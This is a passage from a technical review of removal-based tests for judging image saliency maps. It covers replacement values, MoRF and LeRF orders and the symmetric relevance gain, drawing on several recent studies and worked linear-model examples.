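Picard and colleagues then tested whether the problem is large in practice. They computed deletion scores for over 15 saliency methods on more than 2,000 ImageNet photographs, using a ResNet-50, and varied only the replacement. They had eleven kinds:

- constants: zero, the data set's mean colour, its median colour, or a random colour
- noise: uniform or normally distributed
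- values from the image itself: its average colour, or its own pixels shuffled locally or across the whole picture
- two kinds of scrambling in the frequency domain, which break an image into waves and shuffle either their strengths or their positions

The deletion ranking changed a lot depending on what replaced the removed pixels. It was equally unstable on a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. Insertion rankings were much steadier on the ResNet, over 14,000 maps, and somewhat less steady on the transformer.

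In a linear model, the choice of replacement should affect insertion as much as deletion, so insertion's steadiness needs an explanation. Picard and colleagues looked for one in how unfamiliar the altered images were. At every step of both tests, they measured the distance between the altered image and the nearest training image. They compared the images by the network's internal activations to measure how unfamiliar each altered image was to that network.

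They then marked the steps that make up 80 per cent of each score's area. For deletion, these were fairly few steps, on images still close to the training data, while for insertion the images were mostly off-distribution. They summarise this as 80 per cent of the insertion score coming from off-distribution images. But they chose the 80 per cent cut-off themselves, so the finding shows where most of each score comes from, not an exact share.

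This somewhat supports the preference for deletion in *Making Sense of Dependence*, because most of the area under a deletion curve accumulates before the image is empty.

Picard and colleagues infer that insertion gives a good score to any map that makes the image resemble the training data again in a few steps, whatever the replacement was. If they are right, the ranking is steady across replacements because it mostly reflects how the network handles images unlike its training data. They did not test this separately, but one could check whether, for a single replacement, the methods that reduce the distance to the training data fastest also have the best insertion scores.

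One proposed remedy, which came out of a comparison of 40 removal set-ups, is to subtract the deletion score from the insertion score. In tests, the ranking of explanation methods still depended on what replaced the removed pixels.

### Removing information without making the image strange

According to Picard and colleagues, a good replacement should remove the information in the covered region and keep the image similar to those the network was trained on. They measured the removal of information by the size of the network's logits, the raw class scores before conversion into probabilities. If the logits stay large, the network is still responding to evidence for some class.

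None of the standard replacements did well at both removing information and keeping the images close to the training data. Those that removed more information also moved the images further from that data. Picard and colleagues also gave the network images made only of the replacement, which were supposed to be empty, and it assigned a class to most of them with high confidence.

They therefore generate a separate replacement image for each network. An optimiser looks for an image that leaves the neurons just before the final layer at zero, so that only the constant biases of the final layer contribute to the logits:

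$$\varphi^* = \arg\min_{\varphi} \left\| f_\ell\!\left(\mathcal{F}^{-1}\!\left(m\,e^{i\varphi}\right)\right) \right\|_2^2$$

Here $f_\ell$ is the network up to its second-to-last layer, and $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ assembles an image from waves. The positions of the waves, $\varphi$, can vary, but their strengths, $m$, stay fixed at the data set's average. This keeps the mixture of coarse and fine detail similar to that of photographs. The resulting images differed visibly across nine networks trained or fine-tuned on ImageNet.

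The new replacement gave a better trade-off than the standard ones, removing more information while staying closer to the training data. But both measurements depend on the same activations that the optimiser drives to zero. Zero activations guarantee small logits, apart from the biases, and put the image no further from the training data than the length of the shortest training activation. An image optimised this way might still produce unusual activations in the network's earlier layers. Zero activations can also mean that the network recognises nothing in the image, which is not quite the same as the image being typical of the training data.

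The optimiser works on a complete image, so there is also no guarantee for the mixtures made when a removal test pastes parts of that image into a photograph. The borders of the pasted parts create new edges. Picard and colleagues judged the replacement by the trade-off and do not describe how it ranks saliency methods, so it isn't known whether it would settle the disputes over rankings.

*Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI* (2021) keeps the ordinary replacement and weights the result instead. Its metric, Deletion⁺, multiplies the class probability at each step by a score $s$ for the altered image:

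$$\text{Deletion}^+ = \int_0^1 p(u)\,s(u)\,du$$

where $u$ is the fraction of pixels removed. The aim is to avoid relying on predictions for images that have become too strange. There is a catch if $s$ is low for strange images. A low total counts as good, so a map whose order makes the image strange quickly would gain from the weighting even if the probability stayed high. Dividing by the total weight would remove this advantage.

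### Filling the hole with a realistic picture

The most direct way to avoid strange images is to have a generative model fill the removed region with plausible content. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) builds a faithfulness metric on the image generator Stable Diffusion. Noisy linear imputation applies the same idea with less computation by blending in neighbouring pixels.

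Picard and colleagues object to filling the gap with a generator. In their example, a variant of a well-known one, a network recognises huskies by the snow around them. A faithful map ranks the snow first, so the test removes it. The generator then paints new snow, because the rest of the image shows a dog in a winter landscape. The network's output hardly changes, so the faithful map gets a poor score. If a map wrongly ranks the dog first, the test removes the dog and the generator paints snow there too, which adds evidence for "husky".

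They also show an image in which one mask covered random pixels and another covered a more structured area. The generator was good enough to restore practically the same picture from both, so the two maps would get about the same deletion score.

The husky objection is strong where the network uses context, but weaker for a compact object on an unrelated background, because nothing in that background would lead the generator to repaint the object. How much information survives depends on how well the rest of the image predicts what was in the hole, so the problem should shrink as the hole grows.

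Inpainting also requires choosing a generator. *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) compared four on images for a seal detector. LaMa and FLUX.1-dev often left unrealistic or incomplete fills, and SDXL was photorealistic but inconsistent. The researchers chose Stable Diffusion after inspecting the results by eye. Visual inspection is reasonable for explanations that ecologists will look at, but a fill that looks realistic to a person can still be off-distribution for the network.

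*How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) notes this hazard of generative filling. Its method regenerates the whole input, and it deletes an equal number of items at random as a control.

### Changing every pixel by a single step

Nieradzik, Stephani and Keuper (2024), in *Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs*, alter pixels instead of removing them. They use a standard adversarial attack that changes each colour value by only 1 on the scale from 0 to 255, which is too little to see. The gradient of the network's error determines whether each value goes up or down, so that together the changes push the network away from its answer. The test starts with the fully altered image and restores the original values in the order given by the map. A map scores better if the class probability recovers sooner.

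They applied it to 14 saliency methods and two controls, an edge detector and a map of random values, on 15 combinations of five networks with three data sets (ImageNet, photographs of pets and chest X-rays). These are some of the average scores:

| Map | Tiny changes (higher is better) | Deletion, black (lower is better) | Insertion, blurred start (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 0.562 | 0.295 | 0.707 |
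| Gradient | 0.544 | 0.293 | 0.638 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.488 | 0.295 | 0.712 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.477 | 0.310 | 0.786 |
| Edge detector | 0.315 | 0.332 | 0.564 |
| Random values | 0.281 | 0.302 | 0.528 |

The new test ranked the random map last and the edge detector second to last in all 15 combinations, while deletion ranked the random map last in only two. Rankings from different combinations also agreed more under the new test, with an average Kendall's tau of 0.466, compared with 0.236 for deletion and 0.432 for insertion from a blurred image.

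The curves were also much smoother. When Nieradzik and colleagues restored more pixels, the probability rose or stayed level in 96.7 per cent of steps, whereas for deletion it moved in the expected direction in 64.8 per cent.

These are real improvements in consistency. But the test answers a different question, as the linear neuron again shows. If the attack shifts each pixel by $\epsilon$ in the direction that lowers the output, the fall is

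$$\delta_i = \epsilon\,|w_i|$$

The pixel's value no longer matters, so the best map ranks pixels by the size of the gradient, as sensitivity analysis does. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the falls for the three pixels are 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2. Sensitivity analysis then has an AOPC of 0.35, compared with an average of 0.3 for random ordering and 0.275 for gradient×input. With zero as the replacement, sensitivity analysis was the map that did worse than random ordering.

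SmoothGrad and the gradient took the first two places on all three data sets, as expected from this design. These results therefore don't contradict the AOPC comparison in which sensitivity analysis came last.

The smooth curves provide less independent confirmation than they seem to, because almost any network behaves nearly linearly under changes this small. Nieradzik and colleagues found the same ranking with a stronger attack, but that attack also follows the gradient, so it doesn't settle the matter either.

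They support their claim that the altered images stay close to the training data by showing that the histogram of pixel values barely changes. But an adversarial attack is meant to change the network's answer through a pattern that natural images rarely contain, so the network's activations may still have changed a lot. Picard and colleagues measured distance in activations, and doing the same for these images would show how much the activations changed.

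### When a random map competes with real ones

When deleted pixels were replaced with black, the random map's average deletion score of 0.302 was better than that of eight of the 14 real methods, including Grad-CAM. The differences are small compared with the variation between networks and data sets, so this test did not distinguish Grad-CAM from a random map.

Gupta, Saunshi and colleagues (2022), in *New Definitions and Evaluations for Saliency Methods*, found much the same on 1,000 images from Imagenette, a ten-class part of ImageNet, with a ResNet-50:

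| Map | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion, grey (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient×input | 0.42 | 0.56 |
| Random values | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Mask search by Fong and Vedaldi | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Smooth blob in the centre | 0.66 | 0.74 |

The random map scored close to gradient×input on deletion and clearly better than the mask search, which looks for a small region that matters to the network. The random map came last on insertion. Gupta and colleagues conclude that deletion gives little signal on these images.

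The table suggests why. Scattered removal puts specks all over the picture, and the output of a network that has never seen such specks falls even when the removed pixels were unimportant. The central blob removes one compact area and leaves the rest unchanged, so the output falls slowly. Retraining reverses the order. On the bird photographs, removing random rectangles then lowered accuracy far more than removing scattered pixels did. Much of the random map's success on deletion therefore seems to come from the replacement rather than the missing information.

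Gupta and colleagues also found that the remaining pixels can lead the network to a wrong answer. For one CIFAR-10 picture, the network gave "bird" a probability of at least 0.99 and "frog" at most 0.00001. They searched for a ranking of the pixels that favoured "frog" and added the pixels to a grey image in that order. The probability of "frog" averaged 0.71 over the course of adding them. The pixels all came from the bird picture, so the pattern of grey between them must have helped raise the probability of "frog".

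This ranking came from a deliberate search, and ordinary maps are less likely to exploit the effect. But it shows that a good insertion score alone doesn't prove that the chosen pixels caused the original answer. Gupta and colleagues propose a second score, soundness, which is low if the average probability along the insertion curve exceeds the probability for the intact image:

$$\text{soundness} = \min\left(\frac{\text{probability for the intact image}}{\text{area under the insertion curve}},\ 1\right)$$

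A lower limit excludes very small probabilities. In one photograph, the network gave "desktop computer" a probability of 0.13, but one map reached an area of 0.29 for that label. The map's soundness for the label was therefore 0.13/0.29, about 0.44, although it did very well on the main label, "desk".

The choice of replacement can also affect the maps a model learns to produce. *Learn to Rank* (2026) trains a model to produce maps by directly optimising the deletion and insertion scores. If a replacement gives better scores to maps made of scattered specks, this training pushes the model towards producing them.

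### A recent ranking repeated under blur

*MambaLIFT* (Kakati and Puhan, 2026), a preprint that had not yet been peer reviewed, compares saliency methods using two replacements for removed pixels. Its own method explains VMamba, an image classifier that scans a picture along several paths and carries a running memory from patch to patch. The main method it is compared with is MambaLRP, which adapts LRP to this kind of network.

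They measured the area under the removal curve with the least relevant pixels first, minus the area with the most relevant first. They had chosen mean-colour replacement as the main test in advance, and used 1,000 ImageNet photographs that had played no part in tuning the methods. They then repeated the test with a blurred copy of the image as the replacement:

| Replacement | Network | Lead of MambaLIFT over MambaLRP (95% interval) | Verdict |
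|---|---|---|---|
| Mean colour | VMamba-T (small) | 0.22 to 0.35 | Superior |
| Mean colour | VMamba-B (large) | 0.03 to 0.16 | Superior |
| Blur | VMamba-T (small) | 0.00 to 0.12 | Not inferior |
| Blur | VMamba-B (large) | −0.03 to 0.09 | Equivalent |

"Not inferior" means the whole interval lies above −0.10, and "equivalent" means a slightly narrower interval lies between −0.10 and 0.10. Blur removed most of the lead without reversing the ranking. If Kakati and Puhan had used only the mean colour, they could have reported a clear win on both networks.

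Tuning may account for part of the difference. Both methods were tuned by their scores under mean-colour replacement on a separate set of images, with 15 combinations of settings tried for MambaLIFT and five for MambaLRP. A method tuned on one replacement may well lose some of its lead on another.

For a linear model, the best reference image for MambaLIFT and integrated gradients is the one that matches the replacement, but in the study noise references did better. With mean-colour replacement on the small network, integrated gradients scored 0.42 with the matching mean-colour reference and 2.54 with the average of four noise references. The large network showed the same pattern. MambaLIFT also did better with noise references in the tuning runs.

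Part of the reason may be that Kakati and Puhan ranked pixels by the absolute size of their scores, while the linear rule needs the sign. Deep networks are also far from linear along the path from a flat grey image to a photograph. Gupta and colleagues, who built maps by searching for the best pixels to keep, got a similar result. Maps built with random photographs behind the kept pixels scored 0.74 on insertion into grey, while maps built with grey scored 0.65. The linear rule proves that the replacement can change which method wins, but it does not reliably predict which method will win on a deep network.

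### Damage or absence

The choice of replacement depends on what removal should mean, and there are two views. One is that a region matters if damaging it changes the output, and that the damage should be arbitrary so that it does not favour any particular content. Samek and colleagues took this view when they used uniform noise. The other is that a region matters if the output would have been different without its content, so the replacement should simulate that absence. Inpainting does this, and blur does it less realistically.

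For one pixel of a linear model, damage follows the rule $w_i(x_i - r)$, with $r$ as the average replacement value. A perfect simulation of absence instead draws a new value from everything that could plausibly stand there given the rest of the image, and lowers the output on average by

$$w_i\,\big(x_i - \mathbb{E}[x_i \mid \text{all other pixels}]\big)$$

Suppose pixels 1 and 3 of the example neuron always have the same value in natural images. Damaging pixel 1 by setting it to zero lowers the output by 3. Simulating its absence leaves the output unchanged, because its value can be inferred from pixel 3. The same thing happens on a larger scale with the snow around the husky. Damaging pixels therefore credits every pixel the network uses, while simulating their absence credits them only for information that the surrounding pixels don't already provide.

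Both answers are valid, and for some purposes the choice is easy. To test whether dirt on a lens could disrupt a classifier, the replacement pixels should damage the image, preferably in a way that resembles dirt. They should instead show the scene without the wheel if the question is whether the network would still have classified the image as a scooter had the wheel not been there.

Choosing a replacement is harder for someone looking for shortcuts. Simulated absence can hide a shortcut that fills the whole background, as in the husky example, while arbitrary damage can make irrelevant pixels seem important. Picard and colleagues try to avoid both problems. Their replacement removes content without using the rest of the image, and they measure how empty the result is by the network's own activations.

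Experiments could still show which replacement is best for a given purpose. If the purpose is to simulate an object's absence, researchers could render a scene with and without the object and measure how the network's output changes, which shows what the object contributed. They could then replace the object's pixels in the complete scene with noise, blur, a generator's output or a network-specific image, and see which replacement reproduces that change most closely. The test should include scenes where the network has learned to rely on the background, since a generator would probably do well on objects but badly in those scenes. None of the studies of replacement values described here made this comparison.

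For damage, there is no such standard, because "arbitrary" does not name one kind of damage. Picard and colleagues found that deletion rankings differ between kinds of damage, so anyone who claims that one map is better under damage has to specify which kind. Measuring how far each replacement moves the images from the training data, and checking that a random map comes last, would at least reveal replacements under which the score mostly reflects the network's response to unfamiliar images.

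## Whether to remove the most or the least relevant pixels first

Besides the replacement value, an evaluator has to choose the order of removal. Removing the most relevant pixels first (MoRF) favors maps whose top-ranked pixels are necessary for the network's prediction, while removing the least relevant first (LeRF) favors maps whose bottom-ranked pixels are unnecessary for it. For some networks, the same map does best under both orders. On CIFAR-10, however, changing the order roughly reversed the ranking of explanation methods, which can happen even when the test is sound.

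### Two pixels with the same evidence

Suppose a network computes

$$f(x) = \max(x_1, x_2) + 0.4\,x_3$$

All three pixels have the value 1, so the output is 1.4. Removing a pixel sets it to 0. Pixels 1 and 2 are redundant, because either one alone keeps the first term at 1.

Three common ways of scoring the pixels give three rankings:

- Removing one pixel at a time lowers the output by 0, 0 and 0.4. Pixel 3 comes first, and if ties go to the lower number, the ranking is (3, 1, 2).
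- Gradient×input gives scores of 1, 0 and 0.4 if the network, like a max-pooling layer, sends the signal to only one of two equal pixels. The ranking is (1, 3, 2).
- Shapley values, an idea from game theory, add the pixels to an empty image in every possible order and average the rise in output that each pixel causes when it arrives. Pixel 1 adds 1 if it arrives before pixel 2 and nothing if it arrives later, so it scores 0.5. Pixel 2 also scores 0.5 and pixel 3 scores 0.4, which gives (1, 2, 3).

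| Ranking | Outputs, MoRF | AOPC, MoRF (higher is better) | Outputs, LeRF | AOPC, LeRF (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 2 | 1.4, 1, 1, 0 | 0.55 | 1.4, 1.4, 0.4, 0 | 0.60 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 1.4, 1.4, 1, 0 | 0.45 | 1.4, 1.4, 1, 0 | 0.45 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 1.4, 1.4, 0.4, 0 | 0.60 | 1.4, 1, 1, 0 | 0.55 |

The ranking (3, 1, 2) beats (1, 3, 2) under MoRF but loses to it under LeRF. The output falls quickly only if both copies of the evidence are removed early, so the best MoRF ranking puts pixels 1 and 2 at the top. One copy is enough to keep the output high, so the best LeRF ranking puts one copy at the top and the other at the bottom, where it is removed first, and no ranking can be best under both metrics. If the network took the minimum of the two pixels instead of the maximum, a high output would require both, and the two best rankings would change places.

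Arras and colleagues recommend that removal tests include a random ordering and the best ordering a brute-force search can find. The search would find a different best ordering for removing the most relevant pixels first than for removing the least relevant first.

### Why additive models never disagree

In an additive model, removing a pixel lowers the output by the same amount $\delta$ whatever else has gone. With $d$ pixels, the fall caused by the pixel at rank $k$ counts in $d-k+1$ steps under MoRF and in $k$ steps under LeRF. The two scores therefore have a fixed sum:

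$$\mathrm{AOPC}_{\mathrm{MoRF}} + \mathrm{AOPC}_{\mathrm{LeRF}} = \frac{1}{d+1}\sum_{k=1}^{d}\big[(d-k+1)+k\big]\,\delta_{(k)} = \sum_{k=1}^{d}\delta_{(k)}$$

A map that beats another when the most relevant pixels are removed first (MoRF) beats it by the same margin when the least relevant are removed first (LeRF). For the linear neuron with weights (3, 1, −2), the LRP ranking scores 4 under MoRF and 1 under LeRF, and the sensitivity ranking scores 2.25 and 2.75. Each pair adds up to 5, the neuron's output, so the two rankings differ by 1.75 under both orders.

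*Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks* (Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2024) cites a proof by Hama and colleagues (2023) that the same map is best under both orders if the model is additive. Picard and colleagues state the same for linear models. So when the orders disagree about which map is best, the effect of removing one pixel must depend on which others have already been removed. This can happen because pixels carry the same evidence, as in the example, or because the removed pixels form a pattern that disrupts the network's prediction.

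Both causes probably operate in photographs, because the less conspicuous filling used by Rong and colleagues made the two orders agree much more closely on CIFAR-10, but not fully.

### The argument for removing unimportant pixels

Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, chose LeRF because MoRF had failed to separate the methods they wanted to compare. They were introducing a map called FullGrad. In a ReLU network with biases $b_j$, the gradient×input scores do not add up to the output, and the missing part comes from the biases:

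$$f(x) = \sum_i x_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} + \sum_j b_j\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial b_j}$$

FullGrad combines the gradient×input map with maps of the bias terms from every convolution layer.

When Srinivas and Fleuret blackened the most relevant pixels first on a VGG-16 trained on ImageNet, several saliency methods changed the output about as much as random removal did. They blamed the sharp edges around black pixels, which random removal scatters across the image and which confuse the network wherever they fall. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) includes a random ordering in its own comparison and similarly concludes that removing isolated pixels lowers the output by more than the lost information accounts for.

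Srinivas and Fleuret therefore removed the least relevant pixels and measured the fractional change in the output for the top class. They argue that a method which creates needless artefacts then gets a worse score, whereas MoRF would have given it a better one. Removing the pixels that FullGrad ranked least relevant changed the output less than using the gradient, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM or random removal. They claim only that removing the least relevant pixels first "partially decouples" artefacts from the loss of relevant pixels.

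Removing the least relevant pixels first (LeRF) reverses the direction of the bias but doesn't remove it. Artefacts help scattered rankings, including random ones, when the most relevant pixels are removed first (MoRF), but hurt them under LeRF, which therefore favours compact maps. This would explain why, in the test by Gupta and colleagues, a random map did well on deletion and a central blob did well on insertion. FullGrad's maps are smooth and stay within the outlines of objects, so compactness may explain part of their lead.

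A second experiment gives FullGrad some independent support. Srinivas and Fleuret removed the *most* relevant pixels from CIFAR-100 images and retrained a nine-layer VGG network, whose accuracy fell the most when FullGrad was used to choose the pixels. They point out that a method does well on this test by finding important pixels, but does well on their LeRF test by finding unimportant ones. However, retraining can also favour compact maps, so the two results may share a bias.

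Their measure also differs from ordinary LeRF by using the absolute size of the change. In the linear neuron, removing pixel 3 raises the output from 5 to 7. Ordinary LeRF rewards a map for ranking this pixel last, while their measure counts the rise as a 40 per cent error. Using the absolute change suits maps that ignore sign. When the task was to turn a handwritten 8 into a 3 by removing pixels, however, a signed version of FullGrad did better than the unsigned version that had worked well on photographs.

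Another weakness of MoRF is that adversarial effects may distort its ranking. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020), a review from the LRP group, compared integrated gradients, LRP and occlusion on two ImageNet networks, replacing the removed pixels by simple inpainting. Integrated gradients made the output fall by far the fastest at first, so a MoRF test that stopped early would rank it first, but its curve then levelled off. The review interprets this pattern as an adversarial effect, in which a few sensitive pixels mislead the network, and reports no such effect for LRP or occlusion.

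### Forty set-ups and forty rankings

Blücher and colleagues measured how often these choices change the result. They ran each of 40 set-ups on 100 ImageNet images, combining five replacements for the removed pixels, four region sizes (from 25 to 5,000 regions per image) and two versions of ResNet-50. The replacements were the mean colour, patches from random training images, a colour from the image itself, simple inpainting from nearby pixels, and inpainting by a diffusion model.

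They ranked LRP, gradient×input, sensitivity analysis, integrated gradients, noise-averaged versions of the last two, and a random ordering. The 40 set-ups produced 17 different rankings under MoRF and 23 under LeRF. A swap between two poor methods is enough to make a new ranking, so these are not 17 and 23 different winners. But the top places changed too, as two of the replacements show:

| Replacement | MoRF, best to worst | LeRF, best to worst |
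|---|---|---|
| Patches from training images | Integrated gradients, LRP, sensitivity analysis | LRP, sensitivity analysis, integrated gradients |
| Diffusion model | LRP, sensitivity analysis, integrated gradients | Integrated gradients, LRP, sensitivity analysis |

Removing the least relevant pixels first (LeRF) and filling the gaps with training patches ranks the explanation methods in the same order as removing the most relevant pixels first (MoRF) and filling the gaps with the diffusion model. This fits a general pattern, which the researchers explain with a score for the replacement.

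### How much random removal hurts

Blücher and colleagues remove regions in random order, without using a saliency map, and record the probability of the originally predicted class. They call the area under the resulting curve the reference out-of-model-scope score, written $R$ below, and treat a high value as a sign that the network still handles the altered images reliably.

Filling in the removed pixels with the diffusion model gave the highest values of $R$. Patches from training images did badly because, although each patch was natural, it did not fit the rest of the picture. The choice of replacement affected $R$ the most, with a spread of 0.188, compared with 0.074 for the number of regions, 0.055 for the network and 0.037 for the shape of the regions.

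How artificial a picture looks to a person did not reliably predict how a model would respond to it. Pictures with large areas of flat mean colour look artificial, and they quickly lowered the output of the standard ResNet-50. The other ResNet-50, which was trained on more heavily altered images, stayed confident about the right class.

The researchers also tested a vision transformer, which lets an evaluator leave patches out instead of replacing them. Filling in patches with the diffusion model had much the same effect on the network's output and internal activations as leaving them out. This is their best evidence that a generator can simulate the removal of pixels.

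However, calling $R$ a measure of reliability goes a little too far, because a high $R$ can mean either that the network copes well with missing content or that little content is missing. A replacement that left the picture unchanged would get the highest possible $R$ but would be useless for a removal test. A generator that repaints the snow behind a husky also keeps the output high, because the evidence is still there.

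### Why each order has a ceiling

Let $M$ be the area under a map's curve when the most relevant regions go first, and $L$ the area when the least relevant go first. A good map has a low $M$ and a high $L$. (One formula in the paper labels these directions the other way round, but its illustration of the curves and its definition of the combined score both agree with the version here.) The map's gains over random removal are

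$$G_M = R - M \le R, \qquad G_L = L - R \le 1 - R$$

The limits exist because a probability lies between 0 and 1. If $R$ is 0.2, random removal destroys the prediction quickly, so even a perfect map can gain at most 0.2 under MoRF, but it can gain up to 0.8 under LeRF. If $R$ is 0.7, the maximum gain is larger under MoRF (0.7) than under LeRF (0.3).

The experiments supported this. As $R$ rose, the curves of the different methods moved further apart under MoRF (correlation 0.88) and closer together under LeRF (correlation −0.92). The most frequent ranking was the same in both orders: LRP, sensitivity analysis with added noise, plain sensitivity analysis, integrated gradients, integrated gradients with added noise, and gradient×input. MoRF rankings came closer to this ranking as $R$ increased and matched it fully at high values. LeRF rankings were most consistent at medium values.

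For MoRF, the replacements that allow the greatest separation between maps are also the ones the network handles best. For LeRF, choosing a replacement means trading one of these properties against the other. At low values of $R$, random ordering ranked above established methods in both orders, which is a good reason to discard those set-ups.

### The area between the two curves

Blücher and colleagues add the two gains to get the symmetric relevance gain (SRG):

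$$\mathrm{SRG} = G_M + G_L = (R - M) + (L - R) = L - M$$

$R$ cancels, leaving the area between the LeRF and MoRF curves. A random ordering scores zero on average. They note that Samek and colleagues discussed a similar measure in an appendix to their 2015 comparison, but that later work did not adopt it.

With SRG, the 40 set-ups gave only 7 different rankings, which differed only in the order of neighbouring, low-ranked methods. LRP's score also varied much less across the set-ups, with a variance of 0.0005 under SRG, compared with 0.0110 under MoRF and 0.0128 under LeRF. These variances imply a correlation of about −0.98 between LRP's gains in the two orders, so a set-up that lowered one gain raised the other by almost the same amount.

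The researchers conclude that SRG "decouples" the test from the replacement and resolves the disagreement. The algebra does not support so strong a conclusion. $R$ is the same for every map in a given set-up, so adding or subtracting it never changes a ranking. Any improvement has to come from combining the two orders, and in an additive model the second order contributes nothing new. SRG then equals twice the MoRF AOPC minus a constant, and its winner depends on the replacement just as before. The linear neuron shows this:

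| Replacement value | SRG of gradient×input | SRG of the signed gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 2.5 |
| −2 | 6 | 7.5 |

The drop from 17 and 23 rankings to 7 is therefore an experimental finding about these networks, replacements and maps. It may well occur because the order with the larger differences between maps dominates the sum. That order is LeRF at low $R$ and MoRF at high $R$. In the two examples above, LeRF at low $R$ and MoRF at high $R$ both put LRP first and integrated gradients last.

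Adding the gains can also hide a good result under one removal order. For the network with two redundant pixels, SRG is 0.05 for the ranking (1, 2, 3), 0 for (1, 3, 2) and −0.05 for (3, 1, 2). The ranking (1, 3, 2) is the best possible under LeRF, but its poor MoRF result cancels that gain, so it scores the same as random ordering. The highest possible SRG is nominally 1, but a map can reach it only if one region is both indispensable and sufficient by itself.

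### The final scores and the 2015 order

For their final comparison, Blücher and colleagues used the standard ResNet-50, 25 regions per image and simple inpainting. They added Shapley values and two other methods that work by removing regions, PredDiff and ArchAttribute. PredDiff removes one region from the complete image, while ArchAttribute adds one region to an empty image. They also reported the MoRF gain with the diffusion model, which they consider the most trustworthy one-sided test.

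| Map | SRG, simple inpainting | MoRF gain, diffusion model |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values, best replacement | 0.47 | 0.22 |
| Shapley values, mean colour | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| LRP | 0.35 | 0.21 |
| PredDiff | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| Sensitivity analysis with added noise | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| Sensitivity analysis | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| ArchAttribute | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| Gradient×input | 0.05 | 0.02 |

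Shapley values rank first, but the test favors them. Like PredDiff and ArchAttribute, they score the same 25 regions that the test removes, while LRP and the gradient-based maps score pixels and have to be averaged within each region. The replacement used to compute Shapley values can also match the one used in the test. The researchers found that a mismatch lowered the Shapley values' result by up to about 0.07, which still left them ahead of LRP on SRG. On the MoRF test with the diffusion model, LRP falls between Shapley values computed with matching and mismatched replacements. LRP needs only one backward pass, whereas Shapley values require many runs of the network.

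LRP beats sensitivity analysis here, as it did in 2015, although the network, the way removed pixels are replaced and the measure are all different. The new comparison supports that part of the 2015 result, but it did not include deconvolution, which came second in 2015. Sensitivity analysis is now clearly better than random ordering, whereas in 2015 it did worse than random ordering on one of the three image sets.

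On a pure ReLU network, LRP with a negligible epsilon gives the same map as gradient×input. Here LRP scored 0.35 and gradient×input scored 0.05, which suggests that the LRP maps came from a different rule. Taking the absolute values of the gradient×input scores raised the result to 0.19, perhaps because positive and negative scores otherwise cancel when averaged over a region. The same change made almost no difference for integrated gradients, which went from 0.23 to 0.24.

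Duan and colleagues' Meta-Rank also combines both orders, but it ranked gradient×input first and LRP only fifth. Combining the orders may reduce how much the replacement for removed pixels affects the ranking within one study, but the two studies still recommend different methods.

### More methods and more replacements

Picard and colleagues tested SRG on 12 saliency methods and 10 replacements, using 14,000 maps for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. The ranking of the methods still changed with the replacement. In the main text, they write that the stability reported by Blücher and colleagues does not hold entirely, but in the appendix they call SRG as unstable as deletion and insertion. The appendix claim overstates the instability somewhat, since they had found insertion much steadier than deletion.

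Picard and colleagues think Blücher and colleagues saw more stability because they used replacements that removed too little information. This is compatible with the low $R$ of the training patches, which made the output fall quickly. Picard and colleagues measure removal by the size of all the raw class scores, and a patch from another photograph can have a low $R$ because it lowers the probability of "dog", yet still contain strong evidence for "duck". Their explanation is reasonable, but they did not test it by adding replacements that remove more information to the original 40 set-ups.

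They do not report how many distinct rankings they found, so that number cannot be compared with the 7. Twelve methods also have far more opportunities to swap places than six. The experiment refutes the claim that SRG makes the replacement irrelevant, but SRG may still be an improvement.

Blücher and colleagues later published their paper in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*. In the abstract, they still say that SRG resolves the disagreement, based on the same number of set-ups.

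Papers from 2025 and 2026 use two-sided scores more often than they test them. *Uncovering the Structure of Explanation Quality with Spectral Analysis* (2025) still defines pixel flipping by the MoRF curve alone. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) reports insertion and deletion scores separately, along with their difference, which it calls DiffID. It also reports ROAD, ROAR and a localisation test that removes no pixels, partly because the shape of the removed area can leak information. *Learn to Rank* calls the same difference "Faithfulness" and averages it over three replacement images, a precaution needed only if the difference depends on the replacement.

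Kakati and Puhan came closest to a new test, scoring their maps by the area between the curves. When they replaced the removed pixels with a blur instead of the mean colour, the two main methods kept their order, but most of the gap between them disappeared. This fits a moderate reading of SRG, that it makes the ranking more stable but the scores still depend on the replacement.

### Whether a consistent score is a correct one

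If SRG had produced the same ranking in all 40 set-ups, it would be reliable in the psychometric sense, at least with respect to the replacement and the size of the regions. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (Fresz, Loercher and Huber, 2024) proposes a scheme for checking this kind of reliability in saliency metrics. Validity would still need separate evidence, because all 40 set-ups used the same 100 images and two networks with the same architecture, and a bias that affected every set-up would also produce agreement.

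Testing both orders and subtracting the area under one curve from the area under the other may cancel part of the bias from artefacts. Removing the most relevant 30 per cent of pixels leaves a hole, and removing the least relevant 70 per cent leaves an island of the same shape. Their borders are equally long, so over a full curve a map creates the same amount of new edge whichever order is used. But an edge in a nearly complete photograph may disrupt the model more or less than one in a nearly empty picture, so the cancellation is unlikely to be exact.

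*Learn to Rank* trains a model to optimise the deletion and insertion scores directly. During training, the model must rank whole regions on grids of varying size, partly to avoid shortcuts at the level of single pixels. The researchers evidently expected that a model free to rank every pixel could raise both scores by exploiting artefacts, in which case a high combined score would not show that the map was faithful.

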